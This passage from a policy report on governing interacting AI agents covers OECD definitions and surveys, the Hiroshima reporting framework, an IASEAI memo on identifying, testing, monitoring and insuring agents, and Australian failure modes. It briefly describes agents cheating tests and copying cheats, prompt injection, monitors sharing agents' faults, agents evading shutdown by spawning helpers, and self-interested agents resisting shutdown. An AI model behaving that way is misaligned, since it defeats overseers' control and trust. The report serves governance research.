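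*Mind The Gap* also rejects levels of autonomy, arguing that a chatbot becomes an agent through a change in structure, not by moving up a scale. The argument has some merit, since the OECD's "no action" level can include systems with no loop. However, the survey describes autonomy as the absence of human confirmation before a system acts, which is almost exactly what the upper three OECD levels measure.

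European regulators haven't agreed on definitions either. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the research lab of the French data protection authority, compares definitions from French and European bodies. It concludes that institutions generally take agentic AI to mean a multi-agent system, but its examples are more mixed. Spain's data protection authority allows for "one or more agents", and Britain's applies the term to language models combined with tools. CIANum, a French advisory council, uses a single definition for AI agents and agentic AI. Spain's definition of an AI agent requires a language model and the OECD's doesn't, so the pricing software at German petrol stations could count as an AI agent only under the OECD's.

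The OECD's wording has nevertheless begun to spread. Inria (2026), the French national research institute for digital science, quotes the OECD's definition of AI agents in a policy paper and treats collaboration between agents as a main characteristic of agentic AI. Inria says the paper contributed to discussions in a G7 working group under the French presidency.

### One rule applied to two companies

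Suppose a law required every company that operates "agentic AI" to log the system's actions and be able to stop it immediately. One company has a single purchasing agent that finds suppliers, negotiates, and places orders of up to $20,000. A second company divides those jobs among three coordinated agents that together have the same tools and the same order limit.

If the law used the OECD's definition, only the second company would have to comply. It could avoid the law by merging its three agents into one, without reducing what its software can buy. The definition in New Zealand's guidance, one of the texts in *Mind The Gap*, requires only one agent, so a law that used it would cover both companies.

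Neither definition would solve the problem in the server purchase, where each of the four companies runs one agent. If the law used the OECD's definition, it would probably cover none of the companies. If it used New Zealand's, it would cover all four and require each to log its own agent's actions and be able to stop it, but nobody would have to compare the logs. To prevent such failures, a rule would need to cover agents that interact, whoever runs them, and make someone responsible for checking the interaction.

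## What organisations have told the OECD about their agents

After publishing its definitions, the OECD asked organisations how they build, use and supervise agents. It interviewed 25 for *Agentic AI in organisations* (September 2026). It also added questions about agents to the Hiroshima reporting framework, the questionnaire in which organisations explain how they apply the G7's code of conduct. It published early results from those questions in November and December. The organisations described their own practices in both, so their answers are better evidence of what they consider good practice than of how their agents behave.

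### Who took part in the interviews

The OECD contacted 74 organisations, and 25 agreed to take part in the time available. According to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary of the study, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황*, the OECD looked for organisations that contribute to the infrastructure of agentic AI or matter to their industry, and it wanted a mix of regions, sizes and types.

The 25 participants are 19 companies, four public bodies, an academic institute and a trade association, from 11 countries. Nine are Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and Sakana AI. The four American participants are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. The study doesn't explain why so many are Japanese, but Park points out that two of its four authors belong to the Tokyo centre of GPAI's expert community.

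This way of recruiting probably makes agents look more successful and better supervised than they generally are. Every participant was already researching or deploying agentic AI, so a company that had tried agents and given them up would not have qualified. Two-thirds of the organisations contacted did not take part, and any that were worried about their own safeguards had good reason not to. Thirteen participants both develop and use agents, which gives many of them a commercial interest in making the technology look good.

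The OECD acknowledges most of this. It asks readers to treat the findings as illustrations, and says that some participants disclosed much more than others and that it measured nothing independently. In the study, "many organisations" means many of these 25.

### What the agents do

Software development was among the most common uses, and participants also often mentioned cybersecurity. Agents write, test and review code, look for vulnerabilities, and help respond to attacks. Other agents summarise meetings, draft proposals, schedule maintenance technicians and compare new regulations with a company's internal policies. Telecommunications companies use agents to predict demand from large events and adjust network capacity. That use might not have come up in a different sample, since at least four participants are telecoms operators and the trade association, GSMA, represents the mobile industry.

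Organisations had taken some uses much further than others. Agents that combine market data, company filings and internal risk models for financial analysts were mostly still pilots or experiments. Some agents were already helping consumers with everything from finding a product to paying for it.

Few of these descriptions show whether one or several agents do the work, even though the OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. A clear exception is a multi-agent system that organises a company's internal knowledge so that employees can ask questions about it. Park also mentions trials of supply-chain coordination between companies, which come closest to the server purchase. This fits Reid and colleagues' finding that companies still rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose.

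### Human checkpoints

None of the study's participants reported deploying agentic AI with unrestricted autonomy, according to the OECD post *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, by Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Yuko Harayama. Organisations mostly use agents for structured tasks where people can check the results and mistakes would have limited or reversible effects.

Many organisations rely on checkpoints. An agent works alone until it reaches a point the organisation has chosen in advance, then waits for a person to review or approve its next action. People therefore review only the few actions that matter most, typically payments and data deletion, because these are hard to undo. A purchasing agent, for example, could compare fifty suppliers by itself but would have to wait for a person before paying one.

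Some participants use a stricter arrangement in customer support, where the agent reads the customer's question, searches internal documents and drafts a reply, which an employee corrects and sends. The study calls this "human-on-the-loop", although that term more often describes a person who watches a system act and steps in if necessary. Because the agent never contacts the customer, it sits near the bottom of the OECD's own four levels of autonomy. Such labels are therefore a poor basis for comparing organisations, and it is more useful to describe who sends the reply.

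*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) offers some outside support for the general picture. It found that 68% of the deployed agents it covered ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The figure is a year old, though, and organisations may have loosened such limits as agents improved.

The finding about unrestricted autonomy is weaker than it sounds, because even a spending cap or a single forbidden command counts as a restriction. An agent that rewrites a company's software all night without supervision could still count as restricted. Few companies would also tell an intergovernmental organisation that their agents had no limits. The study has no figures on what share of consequential actions need a person's approval or how often that person refuses, which would be more informative.

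Checkpoints are also harder to place when agents deal with one another. An organisation has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, but that can depend on what somebody else's agent does next. For example, a seemingly harmless message telling a supplier's agent that a deal is likely may lead the supplier to set stock aside or turn other buyers away. A person at a checkpoint also sees only what reaches that checkpoint. In Vaid's experiments, cheating agents submitted code that passed its tests, so a reviewer who looked only at the test results would have approved it.

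### Evaluation, security and responsibility

According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026), the study discusses interaction between agents as a governance challenge, alongside autonomy, human oversight and fitting agents into existing work. Park singles out three problems that the participants had not solved: a shortage of tools for evaluating agents, security threats such as prompt injection, and responsibility spread across several organisations. All three get worse when agents interact.

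Without good evaluation tools, organisations rely on human judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation. A person can judge whether one agent's reply to a customer is correct, but would find it much harder to read thousands of messages between agents and notice that two of them use "deadline" to mean different things. If those agents belong to different companies, a company testing for this would also need access to the other's agent, or at least a realistic copy.

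In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. Any message from another organisation's agent could contain such instructions. A purchasing agent has to consider a supplier's messages to negotiate, but must not obey them, and current models can't always distinguish information to consider from instructions to follow.

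The participants were uncertain about responsibility even though they included some of the largest developers of agents. If these companies had a settled way of dividing the blame when their customers' agents cause harm together, it should have come up in the interviews. The Australian study by Reid and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method.

Participants also complained that agents work less well in languages other than English. Models split text into short units called tokens, and companies usually pay by the token. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so an agent that works in one of them costs more to run.

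### Agents that act for governments

Four of the interviewed organisations are public bodies, including Canada's National Research Council and Germany's ministry for digital affairs. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama describe an agent in a government department that sorts incoming letters, works out which legal provisions apply to a query, and helps speed up planning and permit decisions.

Officials from several governments have also formed a Working Group on Agentic AI in Government at the OECD. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, they say agents could be valuable in public services, but that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to govern them. They say the group exists more because of this shared problem than because of any formal mandate. It is still working out what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice.

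The group says that officials had to ask earlier tools for each output, whereas with an agentic system they set the goal and the boundaries, and the system plans the steps. This raises questions for a government that a company can often avoid. Someone who dislikes a shop's agent can go to another shop, but nobody can choose a different authority to decide on their benefits. The companies' rule of thumb, to use agents where errors are reversible, is also harder to apply in government. An appeal can reverse a wrongly refused emergency payment, but by then the applicant may have gone without food or missed the rent.

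Agents could quickly start interacting with each other in government, because citizens can use them without asking the authorities. If an applicant's agent fills in a permit form, a department's agent picks the relevant law and another agency's agent checks the environmental rules, a mistake by the first can pass through the other two. Unlike the companies in the server purchase, governments have a cabinet or legislature that can set common rules for every department's agents, though it has less control over the agents that citizens use.

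### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

The Hiroshima reporting framework is meant to be permanent, unlike the interviews, which were a one-off study. The G7's code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, and in March 2024 G7 ministers promised a way to monitor whether organisations were applying it. The OECD then developed a questionnaire, tested it that summer, and launched it in Paris in February 2025.

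An organisation answers the questions in its own words and sends the report to the OECD, which publishes it. The first version had 39 questions under seven headings:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- transparency about AI systems
- governance and incident management within the organisation
- labelling AI-generated content and recording its origin
- research on safety and on risks to society
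- benefits for people and the wider world

Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year. As of January 2026, an organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or had adhered to the OECD's AI Recommendation to file a report. This rule excluded organisations in 13 countries whose governments officially support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya. The Kenyan company Qhala could take part in the interviews, but under this rule it could not have filed a report.

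The first round of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) produced 25 reports in 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 of them for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research and advocacy organisations. Nine of the 24 reports came from Japan and seven from the United States, and their lengths ranged from 9 to 60 pages. The study also draws on interviews and a survey of 110 people, mostly recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels.

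The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see what each one means by it. The new version also includes direct questions about the risks of agents and the controls on them. The table compares some of the problems that Bogen and colleagues found in the first round with the main changes the OECD (2026) announced at the launch.

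| Problem in the first round | Change in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Open questions produced answers that readers couldn't easily compare | Tick boxes next to free text in several questions |
| Organisations didn't know whether to answer as developers or as users of AI | Separate roles for model developers, application developers and deployers |
| Small firms lacked the time and staff to take part | A simpler, more structured form |
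| Answers didn't separate existing practices from planned ones | None among the main changes |
| Readers couldn't tell whether anyone had audited the answers | None among the main changes |

### What 31 organisations reported

Organisations filed 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. More than 50 had pledged to take part by the launch, so at least 20 had not yet reported. Those that pledged included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not Anthropic or Google. Nine of the 25 organisations in the interview study had also pledged to take part, so the two sets of evidence may partly reflect the same companies' views.

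Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi of the OECD analysed the information on agents in the reports. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have only a few internal research agents, while at least one has agentic features in thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Sixteen describe how their risk management covers agents throughout a system's life.

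Only eight organisations (31%) describe assessing the whole system. They look at the model, its tools, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to, the work it supports, and its wider environment. Their methods include threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone could attack or misuse a system, and reviews of how the system's parts fit together. Even one firm with fewer than ten employees does this, checking what connectors and other software each AI tool can use and what the tool could do without a person involved.

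The difference between 20 and eight is the most useful result so far. In the server purchase, a test of the purchasing agent's model would probably have found nothing wrong. An assessment of the whole system could have revealed that the agent checked its spending limit only once, because the assessor would have looked at how the agent worked with the company's access system.

It is less clear how far even these eight assessments cover multi-agent systems. The OECD's list of what the organisations examine does not include other agents, although they could count as connected systems or as part of the environment. Even if they do, "whole" refers to one organisation's system, and a purchase involving four companies has four such systems.

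The percentages also depend heavily on individual reports, since each of the 26 organisations accounts for about four points. More importantly, the figure of eight counts only organisations that *described* a system-level assessment. Some of the other 18 may carry one out but not have mentioned it, which would make the true share higher. On the other hand, organisations that volunteer to report are probably more careful than the average company that uses agents, and they may describe their practices generously. I would guess that the share among companies in general is lower than the reports suggest, but the reports and interviews are not enough to confirm this.

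### The debate over voluntary reporting

Supporters of the framework think that filling in a report improves an organisation. Bogen and colleagues found that the work helps companies clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and agree on terms. Published reports can also help customers choose a supplier and write clearer contracts. This could matter a great deal for multi-agent systems, because a company could read a trading partner's report before letting its agents deal with the partner's.

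Business groups also like the framework because one international report might replace several national ones. Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation, sees it as a promising tool for coherent global governance. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce argues that the framework reduces fragmentation between countries' approaches. Companies have an obvious interest in a voluntary system, but they are right that a small firm can't answer a different questionnaire for every market.

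The main criticism of the reports is that they don't reveal enough. Many of the original questions asked whether an organisation did something, and companies could answer yes without explaining how. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some of the largest developers, which could have provided the most detail, relied heavily on links to their own policy documents and didn't make clear how those policies worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues warn that both readers and participants may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise.

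The OECD acknowledged after the first round that the reports were sometimes hard to compare, but making them easier to compare could discourage participation. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and met objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports. Companies with weak safeguards have little reason to volunteer for a comparison that would expose them, though companies with strong safeguards get little credit without one.

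Bogen and colleagues nevertheless want to keep the framework and strengthen it. They recommend that reports include more numbers, meet a minimum level of detail, and state which parts an outsider has audited, when, and with what result. They also suggest that governments and large customers consider good reports when they buy AI or award funding, which would give companies a reason to take part without a legal duty. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one of the assessment's contributors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. These ties are relevant because the assessment favours improving a voluntary scheme, although it also criticises the large developers strongly.

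The disagreement depends largely on what the reports are for. They already seem worth the effort as a way for companies to learn from one another, and others could immediately copy the small firm's method of checking connectors. But they are weak evidence that agents are safe, and tick boxes would make them easier to count, not more reliable. An audit could establish whether a company applies the controls it describes, but only a joint test could show whether those controls still work when its agents interact with another company's.

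The OECD plans a fuller analysis based on the reports it receives by 15 January 2027. If most of the organisations that pledged to report do so by then, the analysis should at least make it clearer whether eight out of 26 was typical.

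## The IASEAI conferences and their five proposed actions

The organisations that reported to the OECD described their own agents, but several organisations need to act together to address many failures between agents. A workshop at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) led to a memo that proposes five joint actions.

### Two conferences in Paris

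IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI Action Summit. Multi-agent systems were a side topic, according to an attendee's notes, SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). Chandler Smith of the Cooperative AI Foundation said that existing benchmarks miss failures that emerge only when agents interact. Zhijing Jin presented GovSim and said that most models failed to share resources because their long-term reasoning was weak. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, noted that finance has long used autonomous agents. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face took the strictest position, saying, "Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed."

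On the last day, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes general points from it, such as preventing AI from disrupting institutions and spending more public money on research. The law professor Gillian Hadfield argued that nobody yet knows which limits and standards to set, but that governments should already be building the capacity to act. Her argument is closer to the later memo than those points are.

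Agreement at the conference is weak evidence of wider agreement because, as the Center for AI Policy observed, most attendees were already committed to AI safety. At the summit a few days later, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the pledges.

The second conference took place at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in February 2026. It drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Participants pressed for international "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*.

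### A memo from a workshop of forty experts

At the second conference, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution ran a workshop for 40 experts in policy, law, ethics and technical research. The foundation announced the resulting memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, on 2 September 2026.

The memo is not binding, and it is not the official position of IASEAI or the OECD, although both have links to it. IASEAI co-hosted an online seminar about it eight days later, and Luis Aranda, who co-wrote the OECD's February paper on definitions, commented on drafts. Its ideas could still reach official rules through the people involved. The seminar's programme, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), lists Sebastian Hallensleben as a speaker. He chairs JTC 21, the committee drafting European standards for the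 AI Act.

The foundation did not assign the five actions to particular bodies in its announcement, and seminar participants discussed who should carry them out. The last column of the table is therefore an inference based on which bodies already have the necessary access or authority.

| Action | What the memo proposes to build | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent identifiers, registries of models, and ways to trace an action to whoever is accountable | Standards bodies for the format, and industry or a neutral third party for the registries |
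| Evaluate | Tests and sandboxes (closed test environments) for conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents | AI safety institutes, if developers give them access |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring, and automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do | Marketplace operators, plus each company for its own agents |
| Report | Ways to spot and report incidents before they spread | Companies and marketplaces as reporters, with a regulator or neutral body to collect the reports |
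| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and procurement standards that encourage care | Legislatures, courts, insurers and large buyers |

The title mentions thresholds, but the announcement doesn't give a number of agents, sum of money or failure rate at which a duty would begin. Setting a threshold would be difficult, because a company could easily stay under a limit for each agent by splitting its activity among many agents. If a rule required human approval for any order above $10,000, a company with 1,000 agents could spend $9 million without human approval by having each agent place a $9,000 order. The rule would need to count all of a principal's agents together, so someone would have to know which agents belong to whom.

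### Identifying agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) draw on a separate workshop with 25 participants to describe a possible system of identifiers for AI agents. An identifier would work like a number plate, which reveals little by itself but lets a registry find the person or company responsible for the agent. The registry could also record what the agent has authority to do. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu think companies could begin with existing and proposed standards, without a new law.

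In the server purchase, the four companies already know one another, so tracing would add little. The profile could have prevented the overspending, but only if the buying company had entered the new limit there as well as in its own access system, and the sales agent had checked the profile just before closing.

The buying company would also have good reason to keep its limit out of such a profile, because a supplier that knew the limit would know how far to push the price. The registry could instead confirm whether a particular sum is within the limit, but a sales agent that could ask freely would need only eight questions to find a limit between $0 and $20,000 to within $100. A single check at signing would reveal much less.

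Agents are also harder to register than people or cars. Their operators can copy them, merge them or split them into different versions. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as one that lasts 20 years. An operator with bad intentions won't register an agent voluntarily, so the system would depend on others refusing to deal with unregistered agents, at least for risky actions such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips.

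### Testing agents together

SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published an essay in 2025 by Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues on the risks of interacting agents. They point out that no framework requires or even enables AI companies to test their agents against one another's. They propose neutral sandboxes where models from different providers can interact. The International Telecommunication Union, the network of AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could coordinate the work.

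A fairly simple sandbox would have caught the overspending. A tester could lower the spending limit halfway through a practice negotiation and check whether the purchasing agent noticed. Any competent agent could replace the supplier's agent in this test. The misread delivery date is harder to catch. That test would need the real freight agent, and would have to run until the simulated delivery because everything looks fine when the deal closes.

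Testers cannot try every combination. If each of the four agents could run on any of 20 models, there would be 160,000 combinations, before anyone varied the agents' instructions or tools. Testers would have to choose a sample, and the sepsis and news recommender experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a result from one task may not hold for another. Developers also update their models often, so results would go out of date. A company that sells negotiating agents may also not want a rival's agent to practise against them.

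### Monitoring and automatic containment

Law and economics have developed tools, including monitoring, for dealing with people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines how well these tools work for AI agents. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks monitoring will often fail. Agents may act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. Some of their work, such as a business decision for an online shop, is hard to judge even afterwards. A person who checked everything would also lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

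AI monitors could keep up, but Kolt warns that they are vulnerable to the same faults as the agents they watch, and that having a monitor may lead people to rely on agents more. Stopping one agent may not be enough if it has created others to help it.

Automatic containment can also stop more good deals than bad ones, because most deals are fine. Suppose a marketplace handles 100,000 deals a day, of which 100 go wrong. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad deals and stops 1% of the good ones would stop 95 bad deals and 999 good ones. Companies would soon ask the marketplace to make the monitor less sensitive. A short pause for a second check would cost them less than a cancellation, though it could still inconvenience a supplier that has already set stock aside.

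In the server purchase, the buying company could automatically check each offer against the current limit before its agent accepted. The marketplace operator could do this only if the company shared the limit. Neither would be likely to stop the deal over the delivery date, since a date in the right format looks normal.

### Reporting incidents that nobody recognises

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* calls for monitoring multi-agent systems as a whole, especially for diffuse incidents with no single obvious point of failure. The misread date is a small example. The buying company would see a late delivery and might complain to the freight company, but it would have no reason to report an AI incident. A body that collected complaints from hundreds of companies could notice that the same field kept causing problems, but only if companies reported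 ordinary-looking disputes and recorded that agents had handled them.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI developers regularly publish a "model deployment card", perhaps every quarter, on how their models behave after release. This would rely less on individual companies noticing something wrong. The card could cover misuse by customers, cheating on tasks and, for agents inside the developer's own company, attempts to collude. Developers already have most of this data. However, a developer sees only its own models' side of a deal, so the cards would be better at showing that a model often cheats than at explaining why two companies' agents misunderstood each other.

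Thresholds matter here too, because a body that received every small dispute would miss the serious ones. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, develops criteria for identifying incidents that need countries to coordinate on containment. One overpriced server order would not meet such criteria, but thousands of identical errors across several countries in a week might.

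Companies may have legal reasons not to report incidents. A supplier could use a buyer's incident report as evidence that the buyer knew about a fault. A reporting scheme would therefore probably need to limit how others can use the reports, which would make them less useful to people seeking compensation.

### Why rewards and penalties may not work on agents

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates work to a person who knows more about it or has different interests. The usual remedies are to share profits with the agent, monitor the agent, and punish misconduct. Kolt argues that profit-sharing and punishment work badly on AI agents, because a bonus, a fine or a prison sentence has no effect on software that doesn't value money or freedom. Shame and a bad reputation may not affect it either.

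Kolt thinks it could backfire if developers built an agent that cares about its own money. The agent would then have a reason to favour itself over its principal, which is the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

Kolt also argues that such incentives often address the wrong problem. A dishonest manager knows what the shareholders want and does something else, whereas an AI agent often fails because it can't do the task well. This is true of the purchasing agent, which would have respected the new limit if it had known about it, but less true of the agents in Vaid's experiments, which broke their instructions by cheating. Those agents copied a cheat less often after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance, so something like an incentive can affect an AI agent, but most still copied it.

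Agents may also serve someone other than their principal. Kolt gives the example of a customer's agent negotiating with another agent that the same company develops and operates. Neither side can easily tell whether the company has favoured the other. A registry of models and operators would at least reveal the connection, and the customer could then choose a different supplier of agents for important deals.

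### Liability for a deal between agents

If rewards and penalties don't work on the agent, they have to apply to the people and companies behind it. Liability is the main way to do this, but several companies usually contribute to one agent, including the model's developer, the agent's builder and the company that uses it. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem".

Applying agency law unchanged could make matters worse. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends partly on how much control the principal has. A company could therefore reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

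Kolt would instead allocate liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. This suggests holding the buying company liable for the overspending, since it could have made its agent check the limit again. The firm that built the agent might share the liability because it could have included that check for all its customers. For the misread date, the marketplace operator is the best candidate because it could define "deadline" once for everyone.

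However, the party best able to prevent a harm may not be the one best able to pay for it. If a small start-up built a faulty agent on a large developer's model, the start-up could most easily have prevented the harm, but the developer has more money. If courts gave too much weight to money, the start-up would have less reason to be careful.

Under US agency law, a principal is liable for harm caused by its negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, as well as for acts within the agent's authority. This rule would prevent the buying company from escaping responsibility merely because its agent had exceeded the new limit. These rules concern wrongs such as negligence, while a dispute over the servers would more likely be about the contract. But Kolt uses agency law as a model for new rules and doesn't claim that it already applies to software.

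The rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this restriction suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. A company could argue that nobody foresaw how two agents would interact. That argument should become weaker as evidence accumulates, because after fifty reports of the same confusion over dates, another case is easy to foresee.

Strict liability, under which a party pays for a harm even if it took reasonable care, would avoid much of this argument. Participants in another workshop, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, favoured assigning it in advance for each stage of an agent's life, from configuring the model to deployment. Each party could then estimate its risk and set its safeguards and prices accordingly. This would settle who is responsible for the purchasing agent, but not how the buyer and the freight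 company should share a loss that arose from their agents' interaction.

Subcontracting between agents raises a similar difficulty. Under US agency law, an agent can generally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and must answer to the principal for what the subagent does. It isn't clear whether the market-data firm's agent would be a subagent of the purchasing agent or just a service. If it were a subagent, the purchasing agent would have to answer for the bad price data it received, but software can't pay compensation.

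Some politicians would solve this by letting agents act through separate legal entities. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create companies that people own but only agents operate, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. A supplier could then sue the entity that made the deal. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that this is necessary, because existing law can hold the people and companies behind agents accountable. They also warn that owners could shift liability onto an agent. For example, if the buying company gave its purchasing agent a separate legal entity with $500 in the bank, the supplier could win in court but recover almost none of its losses.

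### Insurance and procurement

Insurance turns a possible loss into a yearly premium that a company can reduce by being careful. An insurer could charge less for an agent that checks its authority before every commitment. But the insurer would need data on how often agents' deals go wrong, and agents still rarely make deals between companies.

Agents that share a model make insurance harder. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 through an agent's mistake. The expected total is $1 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, more than 20 companies will claim in fewer than one year in 500, so $2 million will almost always be enough. If all the agents have the same fault and fail together, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million of claims in the other. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as much money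 available. It would also have to know which models its customers use, which it could look up in the proposed registries.

Procurement may be the quickest of the three incentives because a large buyer can act without waiting for a new law or years of claims data. A government could refuse to buy agents that lack identifiers or have never been tested with other companies' agents. Suppliers might then sell the same product to everyone, which would benefit smaller customers too. But procurement has little effect on firms that build agents for their own use, and a buyer can't demand a joint test until someone develops one.

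None of these incentives affects an agent with no identifiable principal. For that case, Hadfield and colleagues discuss limiting agents' access to payment systems and freezing suspicious accounts. They acknowledge that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where payments are harder to reverse or trace.

### Ships, stock exchanges and cars

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025), by Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz of the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares agents to cargo ships. Tracking systems show a ship's position, speed and ownership to others, and international law obliges countries to cooperate at sea. The paper proposes similar registries, identifiers and central incident reporting for agents. It suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Hiroshima process as starting points for the law.

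They concede that shipping is simpler. A ship is expensive, moves slowly and can be in only one port at a time, so officials can board it. An operator can make a thousand copies of an agent in minutes and delete them before anyone investigates. Tracking therefore carries over to agents less well than common navigation rules do. Two ships can avoid a collision if both crews already know who should give way, and a shared definition of "deadline" would help the freight agent and the purchasing agent in the same way.

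The memo also draws on financial markets, autonomous vehicles and legal systems. Stock exchanges are a good model for a marketplace because one operator sees every order and can stop trading. A sudden fall in prices also gives the operator an obvious signal to do so. A server marketplace has no single measure that would reveal most failures, and agents on the open internet have no equivalent of an exchange.

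Kolt cites legal scholars who expect the detailed logs of autonomous vehicles to provide a better record of accidents than human memory. Agents can keep similar logs, but their failures can be harder to notice and trace. After a car crash, everyone knows that something went wrong, which vehicles were involved and whose logs to examine. The buyer of the servers finds out about the misread date only when nothing arrives, and explaining the error requires logs from two companies.

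### SIPRI's wider proposals

The SIPRI essay overlaps with the memo on joint testing, but it focuses more on war and large accidents than on commerce. In one of its scenarios, two states use agents for cyber attack and defence, and each agent learns that more aggressive behaviour works better, until the exchange causes real damage. Neither state would want to register its agents or share their logs, and neither could buy insurance against the other. Most of the memo's five actions would be of little use there without an agreement between the governments.

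Boulanin and colleagues also propose a "social contract" for agents, meaning norms that guide and limit how agents deal with one another, but they don't specify the norms. For the server purchase, one norm might be that an agent confirms its authority before committing, and says so if it can't.

The two sets of proposals are not independent. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the SIPRI essay and published the report by Hammond and colleagues, although the essay's authors alone are responsible for its views. The proposals by Hadfield and colleagues came from a separate workshop, so they give somewhat better outside support for identifiers and reporting.

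Unlike the five actions, the essay raises the option of not using interacting agents at all. Boulanin and colleagues describe large-scale deployment as a choice, and ask governments and companies in sensitive fields to consider whether it is a good idea. One of their examples is a laboratory where several agents run experiments on dangerous pathogens and fail to coordinate on safety procedures. After an accidental release, liability and insurance could compensate some victims but couldn't contain the pathogen.

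## The Australian AI Safety Institute's three tiers of governance

Joint tests, shared monitoring and registries of agents all need somebody with the power to set them up. Reid and colleagues organise their study for the Australian government around that problem, and for each failure they record who could prevent it or limit the damage. The Australian AI Safety Institute published the study on 10 August 2026. It extends a report on agents inside a single organisation that four of the five authors finished a year earlier.

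### Six failures inside one organisation

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways agents can fail together even when one organisation configures and deploys them all. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input | A forecasting agent misreads a sales chart, and three other agents act on its forecast |
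| Communication failure | Agents understand the same message differently | A power-grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but fragile. A publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on one model share its blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
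| Conformity bias | Agents go along with a confident peer | A panel of planning agents adopts one member's social-media campaign and drops better options |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent doesn't allow for what others know or will do | One agent orders a huge stock of retro games consoles while another raises the price by 250%, so the consoles don't sell |
| Mixed motives | Agents with separate targets work against each other | A cash-flow agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so a stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 |

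The misread chart illustrates how an error can grow as it passes between agents. The forecasting agent handles the difficult market analysis well, then reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A procurement agent accepts the forecast and places rush orders for materials. A planning agent receives both the forecast and confirmation that materials are coming, so it moves workers from other products and schedules overtime. A logistics agent books a fleet of trucks and extra warehouses in three states. The later agents have even less reason to doubt the forecast, because the orders already placed look like independent support for it. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions of dollars.

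Most of the advice in the 2025 report concerns testing. It advises companies to start with simulations and then expose the system to real work in stages, checking at each stage that their tests measure what they care about, which the report calls validity. For example, counting how often agents express agreement would be a bad measure of coordination, since agents also agree when they have all accepted the same mistake. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page for the report, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), misstates this by attributing the six failures themselves to "a lack of validity".

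### Why the tiers follow governance and not architecture

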